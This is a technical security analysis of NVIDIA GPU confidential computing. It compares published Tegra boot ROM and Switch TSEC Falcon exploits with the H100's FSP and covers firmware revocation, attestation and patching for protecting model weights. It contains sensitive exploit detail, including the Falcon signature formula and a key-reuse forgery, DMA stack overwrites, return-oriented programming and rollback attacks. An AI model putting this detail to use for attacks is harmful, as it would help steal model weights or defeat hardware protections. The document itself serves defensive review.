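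The researchers also used leaked source code. While searching online, they found the boot ROM code for the X1 and its revised version, the X1+, which they say "massively increased" their understanding of the X2. Code stolen from NVIDIA in 2022 could similarly help an attacker understand later GPUs.

The X1+ code contained most of the software defenses that experts recommend against glitching, such as making important checks twice. NVIDIA's engineers clearly knew about these defenses at some point, but the X2 did not have them.

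#### The USB flaw presented in 2025

Elise Amber Katze started with a different device, the Magic Leap One headset. Its maker was shutting down the servers needed to activate it, and Katze wanted to keep the headsets usable. In a December 2025 talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze describes finding two flaws in the headset's bootloader and then using a glitch to copy the boot ROM from an X2 development kit.

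The ROM had a flaw in its USB recovery mode. Katze says it affects every Tegra X2 and demonstrated it on hardware from Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The flaw was hard to exploit because Katze could at first reach memory only through the USB controller, but the exploit eventually gave full control of the chip. The news site Red Hot Cyber reports that an attacker needs access to a USB connection and that NVIDIA cannot fix the flaw with a software update.

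NVIDIA introduced the X2 in January 2016, so the flaw was in the chip for almost ten years before the talk. The 2018 notice remained accurate because it covered only CVE-2018-6242, but it was not evidence that the X2's recovery mode was safe.

Researchers had also glitched the X1 to copy its boot ROM before they found a bug in it. On both chips, secrecy delayed the discovery of flaws but did not prevent it. So if outsiders have never read a ROM, the lack of known flaws is weak evidence that it has none.

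The boot ROMs in Apple's phones cannot be patched either. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) describes a USB attack on the boot ROMs of Apple's A12 and A13 chips that combines a configuration mistake with a bug in the USB hardware. A proof about the ROM's software would probably not have revealed the hardware bug.

### How far the comparison with Hopper and Blackwell holds

Nobody has publicly reported a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM, and none of these cases shows that it has one. The GPUs differ from the Tegras in ways that make some of these attacks less likely, but GPU owners also have more opportunity to attack their hardware.

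| | Tegra X1 and X2 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First processor to run | ARM core | FSP, a RISC-V core (after the EROT, on boards that have one) |
| What the boot ROM reads from outside | Device storage and USB | Firmware in flash memory, with no known USB recovery mode |
| Separate chip that checks firmware first | Not part of the design | EROT, on some boards |
| Protection against glitching | Too weak on the X1 and X2 | Hardware countermeasures of unknown strength |
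| Outsiders with a copy of the boot ROM | Several groups | None known |
| Who can handle the hardware | The device's owner | The server's owner, whom the tenant does not trust |

#### A different core and boot ROM

An exploit for a Tegra would not work on the FSP, which has a different instruction set and different code. According to Zabrocki, NVIDIA designed the security of its RISC-V processors from scratch, including a new method of secure boot. The FSP's ROM may also be partly written in SPARK.

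A new design that avoids old mistakes may still contain new ones. The X2 used a newer core than the X1 and did not have the X1's USB flaw, but it had its own flaw in the same part of the boot ROM.

NVIDIA published Notice 4660 in 2018, four years before it announced the H100, so the notice's statement about GPUs could only apply to older designs without an FSP. Those designs had flaws too. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how researchers used a buffer overflow in signed Falcon firmware to remove the limits on an Ampere card sold for cryptocurrency mining.

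#### No known USB path

A console's manufacturer needs a way to load software onto a device with empty storage. A data-centre GPU has less need for a USB recovery mode, because the factory can write to its flash memory directly and technicians can update it through the server. The Linux kernel documentation does not describe such a mode in the FSP.

But NVIDIA must have planned for a GPU whose flash memory is empty or damaged. On the Tegra X1, missing boot software was one of the conditions that started recovery mode. A reviewer should ask NVIDIA what the FSP's boot ROM does when the flash is empty or damaged, and whether it then accepts data from any other source.

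The ROM also has to read data that an attacker may have written. Before it can check the signature on the FSP's firmware, it has to find the image in flash memory, determine its length and copy it. If it accepted a false length, the result could be an overflow like the Tegra X1's. This attack falls within Gu and colleagues' threat model, which assumes that an attacker can rewrite the GPU's firmware.

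The driver's messages are a smaller concern because the FSP handles them in firmware that NVIDIA can update. A length error in that firmware could still be serious, but NVIDIA could fix it.

#### An external root of trust on some boards

On boards with an EROT, a malformed image would have to pass that chip's check before the FSP's boot ROM read it, which is an advantage over the Tegras. A tenant should find out whether its provider's boards have one, because knowing that the GPU is an H100 isn't enough to tell.

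The EROT would not stop someone from glitching the GPU itself. An owner who rewired the board might also be able to show the EROT genuine firmware and then give the GPU different firmware. The EROT also has a boot ROM that its manufacturer cannot change.

#### An attacker who may own the machine

*CVE-2018-6242* (2018), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity of the Tegra X1 flaw at 6.8 out of 10, or "medium". The scoring system gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access, which makes sense for a phone or console because most attackers will never touch the device.

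GPU-CC is designed to stop attackers including the server's owner, who can restart the GPU thousands of times, remove it from the server and work on it in private. An eight-hour search like the one on the X2 would not deter such an attacker. A similar flaw in an H100 might receive the same "medium" score, but a tenant should treat it as critical.

Glitching is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. The X2 attack used cheap equipment and was done without opening the chip package, so it is not the main physical attack that Gu and colleagues exclude. NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, but it is unclear whether that includes this one. A 2020 NVIDIA patent application described circuits that monitor each other's power supplies for glitches. The researchers who attacked the X2 thought the idea promising but warned that some glitches might still escape detection.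 It is not public whether Hopper uses these circuits.

### What a comparable FSP flaw could expose

If an attacker took over the FSP before it set any locks, as happened on the Tegra X1, they could approve modified GSP firmware that leaves the memory firewalls open. The server's owner could then read a tenant's weights from the CPR.

Attestation might not reveal the attack. If separate hardware measured GSP-FMC, the report would contain an unexpected hash and the tenant could refuse to send its weights. If the FSP took the measurement, the attacker could make it record the hash of the genuine firmware. The EROT could still verify the contents of the flash memory, but an attack like the one on the Tegra X1 leaves those contents unchanged.

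The damage would be greater if the attacker could also use the GPU's Device Identity Key (DIK), because they could then produce false reports on any computer, without the GPU. Each GPU has its own DIK, so NVIDIA could revoke a GPU's certificate if it knew the key had been stolen. But every GPU with the same boot ROM would have the same flaw, so the attacker could steal another GPU's key.

Many GPUs may share some secrets. The X2's boot ROM appears to contain up to 63 keys that NVIDIA assigned to device makers, and an attacker who copies the ROM from one chip obtains them. If the FSP uses a shared key to decrypt its firmware, an attacker who compromises one H100 could decrypt the firmware of every H100.

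The private key that NVIDIA uses to sign firmware should still be safe, because it is not in the GPU. Traffic recorded in earlier sessions should also stay unreadable, as long as the GPU chose a new Diffie–Hellman secret for each session and erased it afterwards.

Whether an FSP flaw would expose the DIK depends on how the GPU protects its fuses. NVIDIA's patents reserve the DIK for SEC2. If the circuits enforce that rule from power-on, taking over the FSP would not be enough to read the key. If firmware has to turn the protection on, an attacker who took control before then could read the key, as Temkin did with the Tegra X1's fuses.

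## How the Falcon's protected mode was broken on the Tegra X1

Once attackers could take over the Tegra X1's boot ROM, Nintendo could no longer rely on the processor that started the Switch. It turned to the TSEC, an on-chip security coprocessor containing a Falcon with a heavy-secure mode. Researchers had defeated this second defense by early 2019.

The attack on the Tegra X1's Falcon is the closest public precedent for an attack on a GPU's security processors. NVIDIA used the same family of microcontrollers to guard its GPUs. An attacker who had taken over the Switch's boot processor controlled almost everything around the TSEC, much as a hostile server owner controls everything around a GPU.

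### How the Falcon admits heavy-secure code

NVIDIA designed the TSEC mainly to handle the keys for HDCP, the copy protection for video sent over cables. Its Falcon has a cryptography unit that performs AES encryption and can use 64 secret 16-byte values, probably stored in fuses.

The Falcon does not start in a protected state. It first runs unsigned code supplied by the host, which on the Switch is the boot processor. hexkyz and SciresM describe how it then enters heavy-secure mode:

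1. The unsigned code loads NVIDIA's signed program into the Falcon's memory and marks it as secure.
2. It places the program's 16-byte signature in the cryptography unit and jumps to the program.
3. The jump triggers an exception, and the Falcon switches to a hidden ROM.
4. The hardware cuts off the host's access to the Falcon's memory and cryptography unit.
5. The ROM calculates the correct signature and compares it with the one supplied.
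6. If they match, the program runs in heavy-secure mode. If not, the Falcon halts.

This "signature" differs from the public-key signatures that the H100 uses, because the same secret key both creates and checks it. The researchers eventually worked out the formula. Let E(k, x) be the AES encryption of x with key k. The ROM starts with h₀ = 0 and processes the program in 16-byte blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, adding an extra block for the address of each 256-byte page:

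hᵢ = E(mᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) ⊕ hᵢ₋₁

It then turns the final value h into a signature:

K = E(s₁, seed)

signature = E(K, h)

Here s₁ is one of the 64 secrets. The unsigned code supplies the seed, which is zero for all of NVIDIA's official programs. Anyone who learns K for an accepted seed can sign programs.

AES suited the Falcon, which has a fast AES circuit but only tens of kilobytes of memory, leaving little room for a public-key algorithm such as RSA. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) gives this explanation for a similar choice elsewhere in the TSEC's firmware.

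The cryptography unit also ties secrets to particular programs. A signed program can have the unit compute E(s, S), where s is a secret the program cannot read and S is the program's signature. The program can read the result and use it as a key. Different programs have different signatures, so they get different keys from the same secret. Nintendo relied on this to keep the console's keys from other programs, including others that NVIDIA had signed.

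### Firmware 6.2.0 and the false memory

The TSEC originally had a small part in starting the Switch. It derived a key unique to each console and passed it back to the bootloader. Attackers who controlled the boot processor could run the TSEC's genuine firmware and read the key, so they did not need to break the TSEC.

Nintendo changed this with firmware 6.2.0 in late 2018. The TSEC's firmware now did the following:

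1. It checked the settings of the chip's clocks, memory and power controllers.
2. It stopped the boot processor.
3. It derived a new key and decrypted the next bootloader.
4. It pointed the boot processor at that bootloader and restarted it.

Attackers could not replace the TSEC's firmware without a valid signature or skip it without losing the new key. If they ran it, the boot processor would restart in Nintendo's code instead of theirs.

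The researchers tried running the new firmware under their own control, but it detected the difference and stopped. They then found from the memory controller's registers that the TSEC had tried to read a clock setting, which meant that its checks depended on values fetched from outside the TSEC.

Tegra chips have a memory-translation unit, the SMMU, which converts the addresses that devices use into physical memory addresses. The researchers configured it to redirect the TSEC's requests to memory they controlled, which they filled with values that would pass the firmware's checks. The firmware then decrypted the bootloader into that memory and wrote its keys there too. The firmware's signature remained valid because the researchers had not changed its code.

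#### What version 7.0.0 changed

Heavy-secure code on the TSEC can bypass the SMMU. Version 6.2.0 did not use this ability, but version 7.0.0, released about two months later, did. Switchbrew's *TSEC Firmware* lists other new defenses. The firmware waited random lengths of time between steps, tested memory at random positions, and switched random devices on and off to check whether real hardware responded. If a test failed, it overwrote keys with random data and erased its memory.

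hexkyz and SciresM say these changes made emulation useless. But the bypass was also a danger if an attacker ever got code into heavy-secure mode. According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, the chip's settings still let the TSEC reach the memory reserved for the operating system's kernel. An attacker who controlled the TSEC could probably have used it to take over the kernel. Nintendo removed that access in version 8.0.0.

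### Flaws in the signed programs

The TSEC's firmware was a chain of several programs, and the new version still contained older programs. One of these, which researchers call KeygenLdr, was signed, ran in heavy-secure mode and had several serious flaws.

#### An authentication value left in memory

KeygenLdr checked the unsigned code that had started it. It used a secret key to calculate an authentication value from that code, then compared this value with the expected one in a table. It did not erase the calculated value, and the host could read it once the program had finished.

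The table had no protection against changes, so an attacker could use KeygenLdr to calculate the correct value for any unsigned code and put that value in the table. hexkyz found this in January 2018 and considered it amusing but not very useful on its own.

Erasing the value would not have fully fixed the check. The developer vbe0201 points out in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that KeygenLdr compared the two values 32 bits at a time and stopped at the first difference. An attacker could therefore tell from the timing how much of a guess was right. Guessing the four 32-bit parts separately takes at most 4 × 2³² = 2³⁴ attempts, or about 17 billion, while guessing the whole 128-bit value at once could take 2¹²⁸, which is impossible in practice.

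#### A size that nobody checked

The same table contained the size of each program in the chain. KeygenLdr used one of these sizes to copy the unsigned code into data memory, without checking that the code would fit. If the size was too large, the copy overwrote the stack, including KeygenLdr's return address.

An attacker could then make the Falcon run pieces of KeygenLdr in an order NVIDIA never intended. This technique, return-oriented programming, adds no new code, so the signature stays valid. The attacker's sequence runs with heavy-secure privileges. Switchbrew credits the discovery to "everyone", working independently.

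Attackers could get the same result another way. A program normally enters a function with a call, which saves a return address on the stack. The Falcon also allowed unsigned code to enter a signed program with a plain jump, which does not save one. When the signed program finished, it returned to whatever address the unsigned code had left on the stack. The programmers of each signed program had to guard against this.

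#### Why an update could not remove them

vbe0201 studied version 8.1.0 and found the same flaws in KeygenLdr. NVIDIA could have written a corrected version, but the chip would still have accepted the old one. An attacker could have loaded the old KeygenLdr with the program that followed it, and obtained the same keys. According to Switchbrew, only a hardware revision can revoke signed Falcon code.

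Nintendo could still protect new keys by having new programs derive them, as it did in 6.2.0 and 7.0.0. This defense worked as long as attackers could not run code under the new programs' signatures.

### How attackers learned to sign their own code

These flaws let attackers rearrange NVIDIA's code but not run their own. To run their own code, they had to find out how the ROM calculated signatures.

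The ROM left some of its intermediate results in the cryptography unit's registers. KeygenLdr erased them when it started, but the next program in the chain, Keygen, did not. Two groups of researchers independently took over Keygen and examined the leftover values. They could read some directly. For others, they could only test whether two hidden values were equal, but this still helped them reconstruct the formula.

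The formula revealed a design error. The ROM calculates its signing key as E(s₁, seed) and accepts any seed. The feature that ties secrets to programs calculates E(s, S) and lets the program read the result. If s is s₁ and the seed is S, the two results are the same, so an attacker who controlled any signed program could learn a signing key that the ROM would accept.

NVIDIA used the secret s₁ for two jobs, and one of them disclosed a value that the other needed to keep hidden. The company could have avoided this by accepting only a seed of zero, or by reserving s₁ for the signature check. The flaw involved neither a weakness in the AES algorithm nor a memory-safety bug.

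Attackers could now run any code in heavy-secure mode. But Switchbrew distinguishes this from a complete break, because the attackers' programs had different signatures from Nintendo's and so could not derive Nintendo's keys.

#### Running under another program's signature

Some signed programs were also encrypted. The ROM checked the signature on the encrypted version, then decrypted it. The unsigned code controlled whether the ROM decrypted the program, and the signature did not cover that setting.

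The wrong choice turned a genuine program into meaningless instructions, but the Falcon still treated it as genuine. Sometimes those instructions happened to jump to code the attacker had prepared, which then ran under the genuine program's signature and could derive its keys.

SciresM and another researcher, motezazer, discovered this trick less than 24 hours before Nintendo released version 7.0.0, and used it to obtain the keys from that version. The trick did not work on version 6.2.0.

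Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a program called sept, which runs the genuine 7.0.0 firmware on the TSEC but gives it a substitute bootloader. The firmware checks the bootloader's authentication code, finds it correct and starts the bootloader. The code is forged, which is possible because anyone with the secret AES key used to check codes can also create them.

### The break in the hidden ROM

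hexkyz and SciresM expected Nintendo to close these routes too, so they turned to the ROM. They could not read its code, but they found that it made two unsafe assumptions about memory.

The Falcon's DMA engine copies data while the processor does other work. The ROM did not wait for earlier copies to finish before checking a signature. It also kept its stack in ordinary data memory, at a position the unsigned code chose. A copy that began before the ROM took over could therefore overwrite the ROM's return addresses while the ROM was running. The hardware shut out the host at this stage, but it did not stop transfers already under way.

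To make use of this, the researchers had to work out what the ROM did without seeing it. They studied the data it left on the stack. They also found that some debugging features that the hardware was supposed to disable still partly worked and showed which addresses the ROM had visited. They estimate that together they spent 300 to 400 hours on this in February 2019.

In the end, they could make the ROM start their own code with any signature value they chose. This defeated the protection that the earlier attacks had left in place:

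- They could derive any key that the TSEC tied to a particular program, including the keys from version 6.2.0.
- They recovered the key with which NVIDIA signs TSEC programs.
- When version 8.1.0 fixed all the software flaws they knew of in the TSEC's SecureBoot program, they could still obtain its new keys.

At least two other people or groups found the flaw in the TSEC's ROM independently, according to Switchbrew. The researchers never obtained a copy of that ROM, whereas attackers on the Tegra X1 and X2 had first copied the main boot ROM and then searched it for mistakes. Keeping code unreadable may therefore not be enough to protect it, even if nobody manages to read it.

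#### How many Falcons the flaw affects

hexkyz and SciresM say that the ROM flaw affects every Falcon with a cryptography unit and that nobody can mitigate it. They also used it on the Falcon that manages power for the Tegra X1's GPU, and recovered a separate signing key. Switchbrew makes a narrower claim, listing the TSEC in all Tegra devices.

The evidence that the Falcon's protected mode can be broken is strong for the Tegra X1 but weaker for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Ampere GPUs also have Falcons with a heavy-secure mode, but their FWSEC program carries an RSA signature, so NVIDIA must have changed at least part of the authentication method by then. The new ROM could still mishandle background transfers, and hexkyz and SciresM do not report testing it. On Hopper, the question is whether NVIDIA repeated any of these mistakes in its RISC-V processors.

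### Lessons for NVIDIA's RISC-V processors

The faults are of different kinds, and NVIDIA's published defenses do not cover them equally. Security Point Break describes NVIDIA's newer boot ROM as written in SPARK. If that is true of the H100, a proof that the ROM has no runtime errors would help with only some of the TSEC's faults:

| Fault in the TSEC | Would a proof of no runtime errors prevent it? | Reason |
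| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked size | Yes | Writing past the end of a buffer is a runtime error |
| Authentication value left in memory | No | Leaving data in memory is not an error |
| Comparison that reveals partial matches | No | The prover does not check timing |
| One secret used for two jobs | No | The program did what its designers intended |
| Background copy overwrites the stack | No | The proof assumes that other hardware leaves the program's private data alone |

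A stronger proof could require a program to erase its intermediate results, but only if someone included that requirement in the specification.

#### Trusting outside memory

The SMMU attack worked because the TSEC checked the chip's state by reading values that an attacker could replace. A GPU is less exposed in one respect, because its reads of its own fuses and registers stay inside the chip. The server's owner should therefore not be able to redirect those reads, but can still redirect what the GPU reads from the server's memory.

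Firmware on the H100 still has to read some data from shared memory, such as the boot arguments for GSP-FMC. The public documentation doesn't show how thoroughly GSP-FMC checks these arguments.

NVIDIA's IOPMP hardware could prevent the attack on the TSEC's ROM by stopping the DMA engine from writing to the stack. The text of the Linux kernel documentation describes only its control over external memory, but a diagram also places it between the DMA engine and the processor's internal memory. The IOPMP would have to be active before the ROM started using its stack, and the documentation does not specify when it becomes active.

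The order of startup also helps protect the FSP. It starts from its own ROM when the GPU powers on, so an attacker has no earlier program in which to begin a transfer. A TSEC runs the host's code before entering its ROM, so that code can prepare the memory in advance. SEC2 and the GSP start later than the FSP, and it is unclear what state their ROMs inherit.

KeygenLdr had a narrow job, but a flaw in it exposed everything that heavy-secure mode could reach. On a RISC-V processor, NVIDIA can use its separation kernel to confine a program like this to its own partition.

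#### Old signed code that stays valid

NVIDIA apparently considered this problem on the Falcon. Switchbrew lists a register "used for UCODE self revocation", where "ucode" means Falcon firmware. Since version 6.0.0, the Switch's software has set this register before starting the TSEC's HDCP program. The description suggests that a program itself checks whether NVIDIA has revoked it. An old program without this check would still run, which may be why the feature did not help with KeygenLdr.

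For Hopper and Blackwell, the Linux kernel documentation describes how the FSP checks that firmware is genuine, but not whether it rejects genuine firmware that is out of date. Attestation lets a tenant see which version is running and refuse to use it, a protection the Switch did not have.

The GPU also appears to tie its attestation key (AK) to its firmware, much as the TSEC tied keys to signed programs.

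This protection depends on the GPU recording the correct firmware measurement before it derives the AK. In the ROM attack, hexkyz and SciresM could derive the keys of any program, old or new, once they could choose the signature value. Similarly, an attacker who could make an H100 record a false measurement before it derived the AK might obtain the AK for a firmware version that the GPU was not running. A report signed with that key could pass the tenant's check for up-to-date firmware.

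#### Secrets shared across chips

NVIDIA ships the same signed TSEC program to many consoles, so they must all be able to check the same signature. Because the check uses a secret key, every chip must contain the secret that key is derived from. Extracting the key from one console was therefore enough to sign programs for the others.

NVIDIA has fixed this problem for the first changeable program on the GSP. The FSP checks that program with RSA, so the chip does not need to contain the signing key. The fix does not depend on RISC-V, since NVIDIA already used RSA for FWSEC on Ampere's Falcons.

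vbe0201 found one secret in the TSEC that was the same in every unit and another that was unique to each chip, as the H100's Device Identity Key is. NVIDIA has not published a list of the secrets in its GPUs, so a reviewer should ask which of them are the same in every H100 and what an attacker could do with each one.

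## Responding to a flaw: patching, blocking old versions and revoking keys

The possible responses to a flaw in the GPU's security firmware depend on where the faulty code is stored. Some firmware comes with the driver, some is in flash memory on the board, and the boot ROM and fused secrets cannot be changed.

| Location of the flaw | How a fix arrives | Who installs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP-FMC or GSP-RM | In a new driver package | The tenant, because the driver runs in the CVM |
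| FSP firmware or video BIOS | In a firmware update for the board, followed by a reset | The server's owner |
| Boot ROM | In new chips only | Nobody can repair an existing GPU |
| Fused secrets | In new chips only | Nobody can repair an existing GPU |

SEC2 is missing from the table because it is unclear which file contains its firmware on Hopper. An operator would have to rely on NVIDIA's bulletin to find out which update fixed a flaw in that firmware.

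GSP firmware is the easiest to replace, but some Linux distributions, including SUSE, package it separately from the driver. SUSE lists both packages as affected by one driver flaw on SUSE Linux Micro 6.0 and 6.1, so administrators of those systems have to update both.

Owners can sometimes work around a boot ROM flaw by disabling the interface used to reach it, as Cisco did when it disabled USB recovery mode on its Tegra products. That would be difficult with the FSP, whose boot ROM has to read the flash memory every time the GPU starts. If an attacker steals a GPU's Device Identity Key (DIK), NVIDIA can revoke the key's certificate, but the GPU cannot get a new key. The GPU would still calculate correctly, but it could no longer pass attestation.

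### Why a patch is not enough

Suppose version 7 of the FSP's firmware has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. Both have valid signatures, so a GPU that checks only signatures will run either one. The server's owner could install version 8, then put version 7 back before the next tenant arrives.

A hostile host might be able to substitute older GSP firmware, although this firmware looks safer because the tenant chooses the driver. The host would replace the GSP-FMC image in shared memory, and the hash, public key and signature in the driver's message, with an older genuine set. That set would pass the FSP's signature check.

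If the host replaced only GSP-FMC, its hash should not match NVIDIA's manifest for the new driver. If the host replaced GSP-RM as well, the attestation report might give the older version number, and the verifier would compare the old firmware with the old manifest and find no mismatch. The new driver might fail to work with the old firmware, but a tenant should not rely on that for security. This attack is an inference from the public boot sequence, and nobody has reported trying it.

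### Version counters

A version counter makes the chip itself reject old firmware. The manufacturer puts a security version number v in each firmware file, where the signature covers it, and the chip stores a minimum c in fuses. The chip runs the file only if the signature is valid and

v ≥ c

Suppose the flawed firmware has v = 3 and the chip has c = 3. The manufacturer releases a fix with v = 4. Once the new firmware starts successfully, it burns another fuse, so that c = 4. The chip will now reject the flawed version because 3 < 4, even though its signature is still valid. Nobody can lower c, because burning a fuse is irreversible.

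That also means the owner cannot go back to the old version if the new firmware crashes under heavy load. The chip has a limited number of fuses as well, so manufacturers usually raise v only for security fixes.

A counter does not help a tenant if the owner never installs the fix, because the GPU keeps c = 3 and still accepts the flawed firmware.

On Ampere systems, according to Nertney, the external root of trust (EROT) checks whether firmware is "still valid (revocation)". It might use a counter or a list of banned versions. This check can cover firmware in flash memory but not GSP firmware, which arrives through the driver and does not pass through the EROT. A reviewer should ask NVIDIA whether the FSP enforces a minimum version for both its own firmware and GSP-FMC.

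### Making the verifier refuse old versions

A tenant can set its own minimum version without any help from the chip, by checking the driver and video BIOS versions in the attestation report.

A program that compares driver versions has to split each version at the dots and compare the parts as numbers. If it compares them as text, it will treat 550.90.07 as newer than 550.127.05, because the character 9 comes after the character 1, even though 90 is less than 127.

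A single minimum driver version may also be wrong, because NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at once. For one set of flaws in September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists 582.78, 610.88 and 616.56 as the fixed Windows drivers. A policy that accepts every version from 582.78 upwards would also accept a hypothetical 610.50, which lacks the fix. The tenant needs a minimum for each branch or a list of the exact versions it allows.

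#### Withdrawing a manifest

NVIDIA can act for all customers at once by withdrawing the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) for a flawed version. If it only deletes the file from its server, an attacker can still supply a saved copy with a valid signature. Revoking the certificate behind that signature is more effective, provided the verifier checks for revocation and fails the check if it gets no answer.

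Each manifest comes with its own certificate chain, as Gu and colleagues describe. If NVIDIA gives every manifest a separate signing certificate, it can block one version without affecting others. If several manifests share a certificate, revoking it would also block good versions. In either case, GPUs that customers had not yet updated would suddenly fail attestation, which gives NVIDIA a reason to delay revocation.

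#### Revoking a GPU's certificates

Revoking a GPU's certificate is the right response to a stolen identity key, but a poor one to ordinary firmware flaws. The damage depends on the certificate's place in the chain:

- The Device Identity certificate covers one GPU.
- The Provisioner certificate covers every GPU whose identity that key has certified.
- The Model certificate covers every GPU below it in the chain, potentially a whole product line.

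If a boot ROM flaw let attackers extract identity keys from any H100, NVIDIA could revoke only the GPUs it knew were compromised, leaving the others exposed, or revoke the whole line, which would also take GPU-CC away from honest customers.

| Method | Who controls it | Evidence on NVIDIA GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation check in the EROT | Probably NVIDIA, on boards that have the chip | Nertney describes it for Ampere systems |
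| Version counter enforced by the FSP | NVIDIA, if it exists | Not established for Hopper or Blackwell |
| Minimum version in the verifier | The tenant | H100 reports contain the version numbers |
| Revocation of a manifest's certificate | NVIDIA | H100 manifests have certificate chains that the verifier checks |
| Revocation of a GPU's certificate | NVIDIA | The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the H100's certificates |

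The tenant controls only the minimum version. The server's owner controls none of these methods, but can delay a firmware update or block the verifier's connection to NVIDIA.

### An example with 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a company operates 1,000 H100s in 125 servers and runs its own CVMs on them. NVIDIA announces a flaw in the GSP firmware of driver release A and fixes it in release B. The company has four verifiers, each of which releases the key to the encrypted model weights when a machine passes attestation. It finds that 700 GPUs run release A and 300 run an older branch that does not have the flaw. (The numbers are invented.)

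| Step | Evidence that it is complete |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Find the GPUs with release A | 1,000 fresh reports, signed by 1,000 different GPUs |
| 2. Build a CVM image with the driver and GSP firmware from release B | A test GPU passes attestation with the new image |
| 3. Stop the old CVMs, reset the GPUs and start the new image | Each of the 700 GPUs returns a new report that matches the manifest for release B |
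| 4. Remove release A and the old CVM image from every verifier's policy | All four verifiers reject a test GPU that runs release A |
| 5. Replace the keys and passwords that the old CVMs held | The old ones no longer work |

In step 1, the company should count different Device Identity certificates as well as reports, because a host could use one healthy GPU to produce the reports for two. The company would then receive 1,000 reports but only 999 different certificates. It should treat any GPU that does not return a report as vulnerable.

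Changing the verifiers' policy does not stop jobs that are already running. A GPU that passed attestation before the change keeps its session keys and the weights in its memory, so the company has to shut down the old CVM and reset the GPU.

The order of the steps depends on how urgent the flaw is. If attackers are already using it, the company should move step 4 to the front and accept that 700 GPUs cannot start new jobs until someone updates them. If the flaw is hard to exploit, the company can update the servers in groups and change the policy last.

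To test step 4, the company has to keep one GPU on release A, with no real data on it, and confirm that every verifier rejects it. Testing only that good GPUs pass would not detect a verifier that accepts everything.

If an attacker has already copied the weights, neither replacing the keys in step 5 nor installing an update will undo the theft.

#### One verifier with the old policy

Suppose the company updates all 1,000 GPUs but forgets the fourth verifier, which still accepts release A and the old CVM image. An attacker can take any genuine H100, including one the company has never used, and start it with the old image and firmware, which still have valid signatures. The attacker then requests the key to the weights from the fourth verifier, receives it and exploits the flaw to read the weights.

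This works even if none of the company's own GPUs is vulnerable, unless the verifier also restricts which GPUs it accepts. The fourth verifier might be a backup in another region, a developer's test system or a customer's copy of the software.

A stolen Attestation Key (AK) makes the mistake worse because the attacker no longer needs to run the GPU. The company can test whether the update ended this risk by comparing the public AK in a GPU's attestation certificate before and after the update. If the key has changed and every verifier requires release B, the old AK should be useless. If the key is the same, the thief can still forge reports, and the company should ask NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of any GPUs whose keys it suspects were stolen.

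### NVIDIA's firmware bulletins in 2025 and 2026

The descriptions of individual flaws below do not mention the FSP, GSP or SEC2, but the bulletins do cover the video BIOS and the HGX management controller (HMC). HGX is NVIDIA's board for a group of data-centre GPUs. The HMC manages the board under the control of the server's main management controller, the BMC.

| Date | Component | Flaw | Score out of 10 | Fix |
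| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 4, 2025 | HMC on Hopper boards with eight GPUs | A BMC administrator can take over the HMC | 8.1 | Version 1.6.0 |
| March 4, 2025 | Video BIOS on the same boards | A tenant can write to an unsupported register | 6.8 | Version 1.6.0 |
| September 4, 2025 | Video BIOS on HGX and DGX systems | An attacker can set an unsafe debug level | 4.2 | Hopper versions after 1.7.1 and Blackwell versions after 1.2.0 |
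| September 16, 2025 | HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems | A BMC administrator can take over the HMC | 6.7 | Version 1.3 for the GB200 |

The details of the March flaws come from an alert by the UAE Cyber Security Council, and the date comes from NVIDIA. The first HMC flaw could let an attacker run code and read or change data. The alert lists only denial of service for the video BIOS flaw.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) also lists denial of service as the possible effect of the debug flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* gives the version numbers and a breakdown of the score. The score assumes no loss of confidentiality and a small effect on integrity. The flaw still matters to a GPU-CC tenant because the verifier checks whether debugging is off. It is unclear whether the attestation report would have revealed the changed debug level. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes the same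 problem in the LS10, an NVLink switch chip.

#### What the scores assume

The second HMC flaw closely resembles the first, but on newer hardware. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) gives its date, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) shows how it got a score of 6.7. The scoring system adds a number for impact, here 5.87, to one for ease of attack:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80

The sum, rounded up, is 6.7. The factor of 0.27 means that the attacker must have administrator privileges, which the server's owner already has. Using the factor for no special privileges, 0.85, raises the ease of attack to 2.52 and the score to 8.4.

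Even a severity score of 8.4 would not mean that the attacker could read the tenant's weights, because the HMC is outside the trusted computing base and the GPU should protect its memory from a hostile management controller. But an attacker who controls the HMC may find it easier to install old firmware or probe the GPU for further flaws.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-33242* (March 2026) describes a flaw in another component outside the GPU, a microcontroller called CX8 on B300 systems. An attacker could use it to change unsupported registers, which might cause denial of service or data tampering. GCVE classes the flaw as a case of internal or debug modes overriding hardware locks.

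#### The DGX Spark

The most serious firmware flaws in this period were in the DGX Spark, the desktop computer with the GB10 chip. A UAE Cyber Security Council alert describes a critical flaw in the SROOT component that gives privileged users access to protected parts of the chip. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* scores it 9.3 and lists a second SROOT flaw, scored 7.8, in which the firmware writes outside a buffer. *NVIDIA Product Security*, an unofficial copy of the company's bulletins, dates the one for these flaws November 25, 2025. NVIDIA fixed them with an update called OTA0.

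Another out-of-bounds write followed in August 2026, this time in the Spark's system firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), which scores it 8.2.

The Spark is not a data-centre GPU, and nothing links SROOT to the H100. But the SROOT flaw, a write beyond a buffer, is the kind of error that proofs in the SPARK language rule out, so a tenant cannot assume that all of NVIDIA's recent low-level firmware has such proofs.

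#### Driver bulletins that include firmware

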